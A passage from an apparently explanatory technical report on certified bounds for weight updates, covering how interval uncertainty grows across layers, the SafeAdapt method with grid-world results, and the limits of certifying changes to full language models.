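The middle term is the uncertainty from this layer's own weights. The first term is the uncertainty from earlier layers, multiplied by the sizes of this layer's weights. If each layer multiplies uncertainty by 82, as in the earlier example of row sums, the limit on a weight three layers before the last is roughly 550,000 times tighter than the limit on a weight in the last layer with the same input.

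Most known super weights are in the first few layers of their models, so a certified box would probably let them change very little. This would be mostly a coincidence, because the restriction depends mostly on how many layers follow, and the method would restrict ordinary weights in the same layers nearly as tightly. A certified box would also allow the largest changes in late layers, where some sensitive weights are. For example, the 1,500 critical weights in Llama 3.2 3B are concentrated in the last layer.

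The certificate would still be valid for its stated requirement, because the calculation covers every combination of weights in the box. But the box may rule out updates that need to change early layers, even harmless ones. The bf16 format makes this worse, since a weight can't change at all if its interval is narrower than the gap to the next bf16 value.

### SafeAdapt

Anisimov and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning, which is closer to how Cursor updates its coding model. Their version, SafeAdapt, applies to an agent that chooses among a few actions. It lists every situation in which at least one action could lead directly to danger, then computes a box of weights within which the agent's top choice is safe in all those situations. During later training, it clips the weights to this box after every step.

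SafeAdapt uses the total probability of the safe actions because "the top choice is safe" is either true or false, which makes it hard to optimise. With two safe actions and one unsafe one, a total above 2/3 guarantees that the top choice is safe, since at least one safe action must have a probability above 1/3 and the unsafe action must have less than 1/3. A total of 61% isn't enough, because the probabilities could be 38% and 23% for the safe actions and 39% for the unsafe one. In general, with M safe actions, the total must exceed M/(M + 1).

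The team tested SafeAdapt in two simple grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid bad ones. After the agent had learned one layout, the team trained it on another and tested whether it was still safe on the first. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| World | Training on the new layout | Dangerous situations handled safely, old layout | Safe episodes, old layout | Success, new layout |
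|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | No limit | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | No limit | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| | EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | No limit | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Frozen Lake, EWC made the agent safer than unrestricted training did, but training on the new reward still overrode much of its safe behaviour. SafeAdapt kept the agent safe in every run, as the proof guarantees, and lost some performance on the new layout only in the largest grid.

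SafeAdapt's certificate protected only safety. In Poisoned Apple, the agent's reward on the old layout fell from 1.96 to 0.91 with SafeAdapt, the same as with no limit. A certificate that a language model still refuses certain requests might not protect its other abilities either.

Several of SafeAdapt's assumptions don't hold for language models. Its agents were networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units, and every dangerous situation could be listed. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ texts of just ten tokens, too many to list. The proof also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, whereas language models usually sample from several likely tokens. Someone must also define which actions are unsafe, which is much harder for sentences than for steps into holes in the ice.

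### Has anyone certified updates to a full language model?

No published certificate appears to cover simultaneous changes to all the weights of a language model. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) comes closest, certifying changes to the output head (the final matrix) of SmolLM2, a small open model. The method guarantees a limit on the rise in prediction errors for any permitted combination of edits, such as reversing the signs of some weights or removing them, and measures how many weights can change together within that limit.

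The output head is the easiest place to get a useful bound, because no later layers can amplify the changes. The classifiers that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues placed on top of language models had the same advantage.

A full guarantee would also have to cover new inputs. The interval methods cover a range of weights but check only a fixed list of situations or a sample of examples. Uddin and colleagues instead proved what one particular edit does across a continuous range of inputs. Their largest standard transformer had two layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. For that model, they could certify that a skill was gone only when the token vectors changed by no more than 0.0091. Replacing one token with another changed them by at least 2.94, about 320 times as much. They also chose skills with exact definitions, such as comparing how many times two symbols appear, and acknowledge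 that real harmful capabilities may have no such definition.
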